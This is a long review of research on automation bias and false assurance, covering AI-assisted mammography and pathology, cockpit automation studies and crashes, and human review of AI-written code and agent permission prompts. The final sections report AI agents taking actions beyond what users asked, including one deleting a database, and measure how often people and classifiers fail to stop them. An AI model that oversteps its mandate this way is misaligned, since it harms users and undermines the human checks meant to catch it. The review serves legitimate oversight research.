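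Sánchez reports that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. In the trial's final results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next round. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial shows only that AI was not appreciably worse on this measure, although AusDoc presents the result as a 12% cut. Sensitivity was higher with AI (80.5% against 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

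According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results by the time its final results came out. A Norwegian trial was still recruiting when Gommers completed her thesis in 2026. The thesis also describes a Danish comparison of screening before and after the introduction of AI, with results in the same direction as MASAI's. Cancer detection rose by 17% and the false positive rate fell by 32%. That study was not randomised, so other changes over the period may have contributed.

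MASAI compared two ways of running a screening programme and did not measure what radiologists do when the AI is wrong, or how sure they are. The AI-supported group could have better results even if radiologists approved every AI miss, as long as the AI led them to enough cancers that two unaided readers would have overlooked. The trial's low rates of interval cancer also do not show that the human check works well. They are low mainly because few women have breast cancer, and screening still did not detect nearly a fifth of the cancers in the AI group.

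Gommers and colleagues had 12 radiologists read mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without AI. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen healthy case. The radiologists' AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with AI. The AI alone scored 0.99, so by this measure the radiologists would have done even better by deferring to it completely.

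Gommers's thesis breaks the radiologists' decisions down by the risk that the AI assigned to each case:

| Case and AI risk rating | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, very high | 634 of 708 | 677 of 708 |
| Cancer, medium-high | 79 of 144 | 89 of 144 |
| Cancer, intermediate | 22 of 48 | 19 of 48 |
| No cancer, low | 529 of 564 | 554 of 564 |
| No cancer, intermediate | 250 of 288 | 247 of 288 |
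| No cancer, medium-high | 22 of 48 | 19 of 48 |

When the AI's rating supported the correct decision, the radiologists made 78 more correct decisions with it than without it. In the three groups where the rating was ambiguous or misleading, they made nine fewer. That difference is too small to rule out chance, but individual cases show how much a rating can sway radiologists. Eight of the 12 recalled a woman with an invasive cancer when they read her mammogram without the AI, but only four did when they saw the AI's intermediate rating. For a healthy woman whom the AI rated medium-high, the number of radiologists who recalled her rose from six to ten.

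Pathologists show the same mixture. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists diagnosed 115 slides of tissue from the larynx, with and without an AI prediction. With AI, their sensitivity for invasive carcinoma rose from 82.7% to 88.8%, which corresponds to a drop from about 54 misses to 35 in 312 readings of carcinoma slides. The AI was also wrong in 19 of those 35 misses, but the same pathologist had recognised the carcinoma without AI in only five of the 19. Those five are the misses most likely to have been caused by the AI, and counting all 19 would exaggerate the harm nearly fourfold.

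The AI displayed a low confidence score on every slide behind those 19 misses. In five of them, the less experienced pathologists followed its wrong prediction anyway and called invasive cancers low-grade or even normal tissue. These five are wrong approvals, but they can't be shown to be confident ones because Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues did not report the pathologists' own confidence. In most of the other misses, the AI correctly predicted carcinoma but the pathologists settled on a less serious diagnosis.

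Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on how often the AI errs. Let m be the share of cancers that the AI misses. Then

change in sensitivity = (1 − m) × gain on cancers the AI marks − m × loss on cancers the AI misses

Suppose that readers' sensitivity rises by 6 points on cancers the AI marks, as it did for Gommers's radiologists on those the AI rated very high, and falls by 32 points on cancers it misses, as in Nottingham. These numbers come from different readers and products, so this is only an illustration. If the AI misses 5% of cancers, overall sensitivity rises by about 4 points. If it misses 35%, the rate built into the Nottingham set, sensitivity falls by about 7 points. The break-even miss rate is about 16%. Two studies could therefore report opposite effects because the AI's miss rate differed, even if their readers behaved the same way.

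Gommers also told RSNA that the risk from wrong AI output is relatively low because AI can perform as well as radiologists. That is right about the average patient, but the 32-point drop applies to women whose cancer the AI has missed. Better software will make such cases rarer, but it does not by itself make radiologists any better at catching the cancers it misses.

*Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* simulates several ways of adding AI to Australian screening, and finds that automation bias improves the results of single readers but worsens those of programmes with several readers. A plausible explanation is that a single reader who is less accurate than the AI gains by relying on it. Having several readers helps because they make different mistakes, and it helps less when they all rely on the same AI.

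Radiologists do not always favour the AI's findings. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study that used AI as an independent extra reader, radiologists discussed the cases that any reader had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they recalled a lower proportion of the women whom only the AI had flagged. They may have mistrusted the AI, or the signs of cancer in those images may have been harder for a person to see.

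An average benefit also has to be shown for each product. American hospitals widely adopted an earlier generation of software, computer-aided detection. Pesapane recalls that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the benefit that its users had assumed, and he partly blames how radiologists read images alongside it.

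## What do cockpit experiments and accidents show about false assurance?

Psychologists studied wrong approvals in aircraft cockpits before they studied them in radiology, and much of the subject's vocabulary comes from the cockpit research. In the cockpit experiments, researchers mainly counted missed failures and wrong actions, so the results are mostly evidence about wrong approvals. One experiment is also relevant to false assurance, because pilots who had shut down a healthy engine later remembered signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed.

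### What pilots monitor

Early aircraft needed constant physical control, and their pilots judged height, distance and weather mostly by looking outside. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, describes how instruments, autopilots and flight computers took over much of that work. Pilots of modern airliners spend most of their time on cockpit displays, checking whether the settings, readings and active modes fit together and suit the phase of flight. A mode is the rule an automated system is currently following, and the same number can produce different commands in different modes.

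Mosier calls agreement among the displays "coherence", and accuracy about the outside world "correspondence". A pilot in cloud can't see the ground, so has to rely on coherence instead of checking correspondence directly. A pilot who overlooks a single inconsistency may be quite wrong about what the aircraft is doing.

Such inconsistencies are rare. The Flight Safety Foundation (1989) noted that computers had become so reliable that pilots would seldom see a deviation. It called watching for one a "classic vigilance task", meaning a long watch for an infrequent signal.

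Skitka recounts that the aviation industry and its regulators had automated cockpits largely to reduce human error. NASA supported research into whether automation was creating new errors. Simulators suited this research well because an experimenter could plant a fault at a chosen moment and know exactly what every instrument displayed then.

### Failures that the automation missed

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran two experiments with 40 people on a simple computer flight simulation. In the first, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions. The system missed some, and participants were supposed to catch those themselves. For some participants, the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, over the four half-hour sessions. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

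After about 20 minutes, participants whose system performed at a constant level were substantially worse at catching what it missed than those whose system's performance varied. Some of the constant systems were unreliable, so near-perfect performance alone doesn't explain the result. A system whose performance keeps changing may prompt people to keep checking it.

In the second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and participants caught the failures very efficiently however reliable the system was. They could evidently recognise a failure when they looked for one, which suggests that the other tasks had drawn their attention away. Parasuraman and colleagues measured missed failures, which are omission errors. Someone who hasn't looked at a gauge for a minute may have no opinion about it, so these misses can't be counted as false assurance.

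### The engine fire that was not there

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested professional pilots used to "glass cockpits", which have computer screens in place of most dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed to report an event or gave false information. The best-known example was a false message that an engine was on fire.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an experiment in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. While preparing the pilots, the researchers had reminded them that five other indicators would help to confirm an engine fire. Almost all of them still shut down the engine in response to a fire message. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other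 signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The shutdown was a mistake by the pilots' own standard, because they had weighed the same risks in the questionnaire and come to the opposite conclusion. It could otherwise be defended. Fire warnings are usually right, an ignored fire can destroy an aircraft, and an airliner can fly with one engine off, so by the earlier reasoning about thresholds, a pilot might sensibly act on fairly weak evidence. The pilots' answers also show that we learn little about checking by asking people what they would check.

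Aviation Today also reports an earlier comparison in which 75% of crews with an automatic checklist shut down an engine, against 25% of crews with a paper one. This is probably the 1992 simulation by Mosier, Palmer and Degani, in which crews had to decide which of two engines was more badly damaged, and which Skitka used as the model for a later questionnaire. The comparison supports the idea that the automation influenced the decision. The false fire message alone cannot support it, because Aviation Today reports no comparison group of pilots who handled the same event without the message.

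### Remembering evidence that never appeared

Some pilots in the 1998 experiment said they had shut down the engine because several indicators confirmed the fire. The researchers controlled what the simulator displayed and knew that those indicators had not been present. Mosier calls this "phantom memory" and also reports it from a second simulator experiment, published in 2001.

Mosier and colleagues describe pilots as likely to form false memories of this kind, but Mosier's 2009 account gives no number. We therefore know that these memories occur among professionals, but not how common they are. Mosier suggests that experience can make the problem worse, because experienced pilots know which signs accompany a fire and may "see" what they expect. That is plausible, but the experiment included only glass-cockpit pilots, with no novices for comparison.

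False memories matter because people base their confidence partly on the evidence they think they have. Suppose that the fire message alone makes a fire four times as likely as no fire, a probability of 80%. Suppose also that two other indicators each appear in 90% of real fires and in 18% of false alarms, independently of each other. Each indicator is then five times as likely to appear if the fire is real:

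odds of fire if both appeared = 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 to 1, or about 99%

odds of fire if neither appeared = 4 × (0.10 ÷ 0.82)² ≈ 0.06 to 1, or about 6%

A pilot who honestly but wrongly remembers seeing both indicators could report 99% confidence and defend it with sound reasoning, even though the evidence the simulator displayed would support only 6%. Better arithmetic would not help, because the pilot is reasoning from misremembered evidence.

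The pilots with false memories may have believed at the time that they saw the indicators, in which case they probably felt sure, and the shutdowns were false assurance. Or they may have acted on the message alone and filled in the rest later, when asked for reasons. In that case they may have felt doubtful in the moment, and a confidence rating taken after the flight would overstate how sure they had been. Interviews after the flight can't show which happened. Grigorev's recollection that the command to delete his database had made sense has the same weakness.

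A researcher can reduce the problem by asking the checker for a confidence rating as soon as the checker decides, and by asking separately which evidence the checker looked at. The researcher can then check the second answer against an independent record, such as a log of opened files or the kind of eye tracking used in mammography research.

### Failing to look, or looking and dismissing

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published a flight experiment with students that used simpler displays than the pilots had but added a group without automation. Students with the automated aid followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. They also often missed events that the aid failed to announce, while students without it almost never missed those events.

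In a questionnaire at the end of the session, students who agreed that the aid allowed them to "off-load responsibility" tended to have followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of .66, where 1 would be a perfect match), and so did students who thought that it made them more accurate (.59). Skitka writes that the students who found the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and calls the overall picture somewhat contradictory. But the report's own table suggests the reverse, which would resolve the contradiction. Students who estimated that a larger share of the instructions were wrong followed fewer wrong instructions (−.44).

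The students as a group underrated the aid but still made errors by following it. Those who rated it lowest followed it least, but this doesn't establish that distrust protected them. A student who kept checking the gauges would have caught more of the aid's mistakes and so counted more of them after the session.

Skitka wanted to know whether people make commission errors because they never look at the other evidence or because they look and discount it. In a follow-up, 70 students read about a flight in which a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated that the other engine was failing. They chose which engine to shut down 18 times, and each time the text stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. Most students chose whichever source was more reliable.

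Skitka concludes that people in the flight simulations probably failed to look. The follow-up shows that students don't automatically prefer a computer when they are shown both readings. But they didn't have to notice the conflict while doing something else, which is the difficulty that matters most in a cockpit. The average also concealed a split, with one cluster of students leaning towards the computer and another towards the gauges.

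The pilots' false memories fit neither explanation neatly, since pilots who remember an indicator believe they looked at it. Pilots do respond to a conflict once they notice it. In a 2007 experiment by Mosier and others, pilots who encountered contradictory information took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more, although they were less thorough when pressed for time. In mammography, by contrast, radiologists had looked for some time at most of the cancers they missed. How often checkers fail to look, rather than dismiss what they see, may well depend on how hard the evidence is to interpret.

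### Does a second crew member help?

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. If each person alone missed 31% of the events that the automation failed to announce, and their misses were independent, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time (0.31 × 0.31).

Skitka's second experiment tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, a "pilot" did the tracking and pressed the buttons, while a "co-pilot" helped monitor and did multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Overall, participants missed an average of 1.85 events and followed an average of 3.25 wrong instructions.

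Pairs did no better than individuals on either kind of error, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also report in the published version. If the members of each pair had checked independently, they would have missed about two thirds fewer events, and an experiment of this size should easily have detected that difference. A prompt to "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference, though training about automation bias reduced commission errors. The errors in this experiment are again wrong approvals, and there was no measure of how sure the students were.

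One explanation is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people working in threes made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. The multiplication problems may also explain the result, because they divided the co-pilot's attention as well as the pilot's. The result may therefore apply less to a co-pilot who only has to monitor.

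Researchers at NASA's Ames centre ran a parallel simulation with professional crews, and automation bias persisted. But every crew had two pilots, so the simulation cannot show how much worse one pilot would have done. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals.

### Two accidents

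In January 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed into mountains several miles short of the airport at Strasbourg. Mosier cites the official French investigation and quotes an account by Charles Billings of NASA. The pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. They entered "−33", but the autopilot was in a mode that controlled the rate of descent instead of the angle, so the entry set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

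At a ground speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent would have meant just under 900 feet per minute, so the aircraft descended nearly four times as fast as it should have. Neither the active mode nor the rate of descent matched the plan, but the number the pilots had entered looked right. Neither pilot survived, and Billings reports their intention only as what investigators believed it to be.

Asiana Flight 214, a Boeing 777, crashed while landing at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three passengers died, and KQED reports nearly 200 injuries. The pilots survived. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, established the sequence of events in detail. AINonline's *Asiana 214* reports that the autopilot's target altitude was 3,000 feet.

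| What the flying pilot did | What the automation did | What contradicted the pilots' plan |
|---|---|---|
| Selected "flight level change" to descend faster | Began to climb towards 3,000 feet | The climb, which the pilot noticed |
| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle | The autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, went into HOLD and stopped controlling speed | The mode display, which none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed |
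| Lowered the nose and continued past 500 feet | Left the engines at idle | The idle thrust, and a descent of about 1,200 feet per minute where about 700 was right |
| Continued the approach below the proper path | Left the engines at idle | Falling airspeed, and red lights beside the runway |

The crew became aware of the low speed and height at about 200 feet, but did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away in time.

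By then the crew had missed several chances to notice the HOLD mode. The flying pilot did not call out the mode change when selecting "flight level change", according to *Operational Factors*, a presentation by NTSB investigators. The pilot monitoring was probably waiting for the aircraft to slow down enough to extend the flaps further, according to AINonline. Asiana's procedures also required the crew to switch off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, at the same time. This would have returned the autothrottle to controlling speed, but the two were never off at once.

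The board blamed the pilots' mismanagement of the approach, including their confusion about whether the autothrottle was maintaining speed. The Christian Science Monitor's *NTSB: Asiana pilots to blame for crash in San Francisco* reports that the board also named the autothrottle's complexity and Boeing's unclear training materials as contributing factors. AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, adds that the systems behaved as designed and that fatigue played a part.

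Interpretations of these findings differ. Christopher Hart, the board's acting chairman, thought the crew had "over-relied on automated systems they did not fully understand". According to KQED, Asiana argued that the pilots had reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough, and that Boeing should have designed it to do so. AINonline (2014) reports that the airline also complained that the low-speed alert came too late to allow a recovery. Asiana had an interest in sharing the blame, but American and European regulators had warned Boeing about the autothrottle before the crash.

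Hart's statement combines two causes that need different remedies. A pilot who knows that HOLD switches off speed control but doesn't look at the mode display needs to monitor better, while one who looks but doesn't know what HOLD means needs better training or a simpler autothrottle. Both causes probably contributed, since the crew never noted the mode and the board also found the training materials unclear.

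It is also uncertain whether this was false assurance. Wings Magazine reports that the pilots assumed the autothrottle was maintaining their speed. They may never have considered whether that was true, which is different from checking the speed and feeling sure it was safe. Nobody could measure the crew's confidence during the approach, and their later accounts are open to the same doubts as those of the pilots who remembered a fire.

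Even well-reconstructed accidents cannot give a rate of wrong approvals, which is the share of dangerous automation states that crews overlook. Investigators study a crash because a crew did not correct a problem in time, so their sample omits crews who corrected the same problem in time and crews who overlooked it but landed safely. The report on Flight 214 would have read much the same whether pilots overlooked HOLD in 10 of every 1,000 similar approaches or in 600. Hindsight also makes the contradictory signs look more prominent than they were to a crew busy landing an aircraft.

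### How a cockpit differs from other checking tasks

Research on monitoring has spread from airliners to other automated systems. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) uses a simulated drone task to examine how the kind of error an aid tends to make affects people's trust in it and dependence on it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats automation bias as a general problem for people who oversee AI.

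Results from cockpits may not transfer directly to people who review text, images or code, because a pilot usually has an independent and very accurate source to check against. Skitka's students knew that their gauges were never wrong and could have checked the automation with one glance. A radiologist has no comparable gauge for cancer, and a programmer reviewing plausible code must work out what it will do. The cockpit experiments are therefore better evidence about people who fail to look than about people who look carefully and still misjudge what they see.

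Pilots also often approve by doing nothing. The crew of Flight 214 did not notice that the automation had stopped controlling airspeed, so they let the change stand without ever being asked to accept it. A programmer usually has to click or type before a command runs, which gives them a chance to stop. Reviewers can usually take longer than pilots, too. In Skitka's simulation, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds whether or not the student had responded, and pilots on approach have little more time than that.

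Cockpit automation makes errors much less often than current language models do, so a reviewer of AI-written text or code has more reason to keep looking for them. But a pilot's mistake tends to become apparent quickly, and flight recorders preserve what the instruments displayed. A reviewer who approves a subtle error in a document or program may never find out, and can go on confidently approving the same kind of mistake for years.

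## How often do people approve faulty code and dangerous agent actions?

Programmers now check AI output in at least three ways. They read code that an AI wrote and decide whether to use it, they review code with an AI's comments beside it, and they answer permission prompts from agents that want to run a command or change a file. A reviewer may spend an hour on one program, while someone answering a permission prompt often takes a few seconds. Experiments have found many wrong approvals and missed faults, but only a few measured how sure the checker felt.

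### Using code that an AI wrote

The best-known experiment on AI-written code is now of mainly historical interest, because it used Codex, an early OpenAI model. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people five short programming tasks in which it was easy to make a security mistake. Of these, 33 could use an assistant built on Codex and 14 could not, though everyone could search the web. Two thirds were undergraduates, and only 15% wrote code professionally. This is how often they wrote a fully secure answer:

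| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in the language C | 21% | 14% |

In the file task, one participant asked the assistant for a function that would open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", and accepted code that checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". A path such as "/safedir/../secrets" passes that check but leads outside the folder, because the two dots refer to the parent folder.

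The difference in security across all five tasks narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjusting for participants' backgrounds (p = .056). The difference was clearer for some mistakes. Twelve of the 33 people with the assistant wrote database code that an attacker could take over by entering commands in place of a name, compared with one of the 14 without it (p = .041).

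Perry and colleagues also asked participants how secure they thought each answer was. On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among participants who wrote insecure code on the encryption task, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. These ratings come close to measuring false assurance, because participants didn't know whether their answers were right.

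The comparison involves very few people, though. Six of the 14 people without the assistant wrote fully secure encryption code, so the 2.0 is an average over at most eight people. Participants could also edit the assistant's code or ignore it and write their own, and on the C task nobody copied its output directly. An insecure answer therefore did not always mean that the participant had approved the assistant's code.

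Other experiments give a mixed picture of the security effect. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people writing C with an assistant produced only 10% more security bugs than people without one. That fits Perry's own C task, where the assistant made no clear difference. The same paper cites a 2023 replication of earlier work, which found that the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) describes an experiment by Oh and colleagues with 30 professionals, who were more likely to write insecure code when the researchers had poisoned the tool to suggest it. These studies used different tools and tasks from Perry's, so they do not replicate Perry's finding about belief. Models have also improved greatly since Codex, so its error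 rates are a poor guide to those of newer models.

Professionals might check more carefully than students, particularly when they know that an AI wrote the code. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files. The code came from human-written open-source projects, but labels attributed some passages to an AI tool and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced them. The same passages had labels for some participants but not for others, so any difference in how people read them was due to the label rather than the quality of the code.

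Participants looked longer at labelled code. The effect was negligible for very short or simple passages, but they looked at a 25-line passage for about 15 seconds longer when it was labelled, an increase of 60%. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps between the points where the eyes rest as a sign of close, line-by-line reading, but the jumps were no shorter on labelled code. The researchers conclude that participants spent more time on labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly, although many participants said they had been more thorough. Participants may have spent part of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt, which 14 of them said they had used in their review.

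Participants could approve each file, comment or request changes, and every file contained planted faults, so any approval would have been wrong. But Khojah and colleagues told participants that their performance would not be assessed, and did not check whether anyone found the faults, so the experiment gives no rate of wrong approvals. It also did not measure how sure participants were of their verdicts. Looking at the files for longer could have helped participants find more faults, even if their eyes moved in the same way.

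### Reviewing code with an AI's comments beside it

When an AI comments on code, the reviewer must check whether its comments are right and whether it missed anything. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested both with 29 developers, who had 11 years of programming experience on average. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, ranging from misleading documentation to errors of logic. The developers wrote 72 reviews, 24 without help, 24 starting from a review by ChatGPT (running GPT-4), and 24 starting from a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted problem.

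On average, the developers kept 89% of the problems that ChatGPT had raised. Some of these were correct but trivial, so keeping one was not necessarily a mistake. Two outside developers rated the seriousness of the problems from 1 to 3, giving the planted ones an average of 2.2 and ChatGPT's additional ones 1.6.

The greater harm came from the problems ChatGPT missed. Its reviews covered 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from these reviews found a median of 50%, the same as developers who had no help. ChatGPT's list therefore seems to have replaced some of their own searching. If they kept nearly all of the planted problems on the list, they found perhaps a fifth of those missing from it, although those may have been harder to find. For example, ChatGPT missed that a function for converting numbers to base 16 used base 8.

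The developers' comments also suggest that they searched less widely when they started from ChatGPT's review. The 24 reviews written without help included comments on 484 different lines of code in total, while the 24 that started from ChatGPT's comments included comments on 371. Mammogram readers also became worse at finding cancers that the software had not marked. Missing a problem that the software did not flag is an omission error, and the reviewers could have made such errors whether or not they felt sure that the rest of the code was sound.

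Tufano and colleagues asked developers to rate their confidence in each review from 1 to 5 when they finished it. The average was 3.5 without help, 3.7 with ChatGPT's review and 3.8 with the complete review, and these differences could easily be due to chance. This is evidence against the idea that AI help generally makes checkers more confident. Tufano and colleagues suggest that a list of problems doesn't make reviewers more confident because it doesn't help them understand the program.

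The evidence is weak because the experiment was small. After adjusting for the program and the developer's experience, the estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on confidence was 0.10 points, with a standard error of 0.21. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 0.5, which would be substantial on a five-point scale.

Average confidence can also stay stable when many reviewers are falsely assured. In the two conditions without the complete list, developers missed at least one planted problem in 36 of 48 reviews, yet average confidence in both conditions was above the middle of the scale. Counting the cases of false assurance would require the confidence ratings for those 36 reviews separately, along with the developers' verdicts on whether the code was fit to use, which they did not have to give.

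### Answering permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

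Only 143 testers stopped the command, or 13.6%. The other 910 approved it. Anthropic also ran the same commands through "auto mode", in which an AI classifier decides whether to block an action, and it stopped 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped 6 that it had allowed. The rest of the overlap follows by subtraction:

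| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding human review to the classifier would have helped little. Of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, people stopped 6, or about 5%, which is lower than their rate for all the commands. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

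Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the idea that repetition reduces attention. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. If it did not, the testers who got that far may have been faster and less careful from the start.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in these figures, which it published while announcing that the classifier would become the default for most of its paying users. The article does not list the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was. Testers had no systems of their own at stake, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. The classifier's score also depends on the test. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that the classifier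 missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted.

Even with these limits, 13.6% is not a good result for people, but the experiment didn't measure confidence. Some testers may have read the command and judged it safe, while others may have clicked without forming a view. All 910 approvals were wrong, but the share that were false assurance is unknown.

Figures from ordinary use of Claude Code are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% in its earlier article. It acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so a perfect checker might also approve nearly all of them. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, users who approve 86% of the dangerous prompts will have an overall approval rate less than a tenth of a percentage point higher than if they approved none of them. The 97%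 figure is therefore almost no evidence of how well people catch dangerous commands.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before starting a task, so the high approval rate for prompts is evidently not due to a general habit of saying yes. But a plan gives people more to disagree with. A user may reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem or because they have thought of a better approach. The difference in rates therefore does not show that people detect dangerous steps in plans any better than they detect dangerous commands.

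Many agent actions never reach a human checker. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, as they were for Alexey Grigorev. It also found that about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line have created rules that allow some commands without a prompt. When an agent does damage under such a setting, the user approved a general rule in advance, not the particular action. That can be careless, but it is a different mistake from reading a dangerous command and judging it safe.

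People outside the software industry approved fewer unwanted actions in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and money. The assistant carried out 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 96 of 238 unwanted actions, or 40.3%.

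The approval rate depended heavily on the action. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which they hadn't asked for but many people might welcome. Only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the airport call, the approval rate falls to 32.4%. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task did not require it, so some people who approved these actions may have reasonably changed their minds rather than missed a flaw.

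Signal detection measures allow a rough comparison between the two experiments. Yan's 34 participants rejected about 60% of the overreaching actions and 6% of the required ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8 and a threshold (c) of about 0.7. Anthropic does not report how often its testers rejected safe commands. If they rejected 3% of them, as users in general do, their d′ was about 0.8 and their c about 1.5. On that assumption, the testers were worse than Yan's participants at recognising bad actions and more inclined to approve actions in general.

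Differences in the tasks could explain much of this. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions such as "Read private messages", while the testers saw commands. More than a third of the simulated actions were unwanted, so participants were often reminded that the assistant could overreach. They also answered only 18 prompts, taking about eight seconds on each, so they had less time to fall into a habit.

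Yan also tested a design in which 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They mostly chose "ask", and then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that the assistant asked about. Those requests included 56 actions that the same people had said before the session an assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine had shown a similar gap between what they said was necessary and what they did, although Yan's participants gave their opinion before they acted.

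Participants felt highly in control whichever design they used. More unwanted actions went through when participants set rules, yet these participants did not reliably report more uncertainty than the others. This gives some reason to suspect false assurance, but participants rated these feelings only once, at the end of the session, and not for the unwanted actions in particular.

Programmers' own accounts suggest that they approve agents' actions with very different degrees of conviction. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners who use agents and surveyed another 115. One interviewee described hoping that the agent "does the right thing". Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission prompts, 47.7% said they read the prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said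 they had become less careful over time. People may not report their own habits accurately, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher.

In the full survey, 62.6% of respondents also expressed doubt about whether agents were doing what they claimed. Some people evidently keep using and approving an agent's work while unsure about it, and any wrong approvals they give then would not count as false assurance.

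### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can usually run automated tests on code as well as read it. These tests feed the code some inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A failed test is strong evidence of a fault, but a pass is weaker evidence that the code is sound, because the tests cover only what their author thought to include. Someone who treats a pass as proof can make a real effort to check faulty code and still confidently approve it.

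Two of Perry's participants did try to check their code. One fixed an error in the assistant's code for signing messages, wrote tests and submitted the code once it passed them. The code worked but was not secure. On the C task, another participant's tests missed several faults, including a block of memory that was too small for the text it had to hold. Both people had checked whether the code did its job rather than whether an attacker could exploit it.

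METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has measured how misleading it can be when code passes automated tests. Four maintainers (people who decide which changes a project accepts) reviewed 296 AI-written patches from three projects. The patches were solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that is based on real faults and requests in open-source software and grades solutions with automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch, but METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests.

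The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the automated grader. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, which METR estimated by having them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only about 68% of these. Without the adjustment, they accepted between a third and a half as many AI patches as the grader did.

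Suppose 60 of 100 patches pass the tests, half of those are acceptable, and none of the failures are. A reviewer should give a patch a 30% chance of being acceptable before seeing its test results and a 50% chance after it passes. The tests are useful, but a reviewer who felt 95% sure of a patch because it passed would be badly overconfident.

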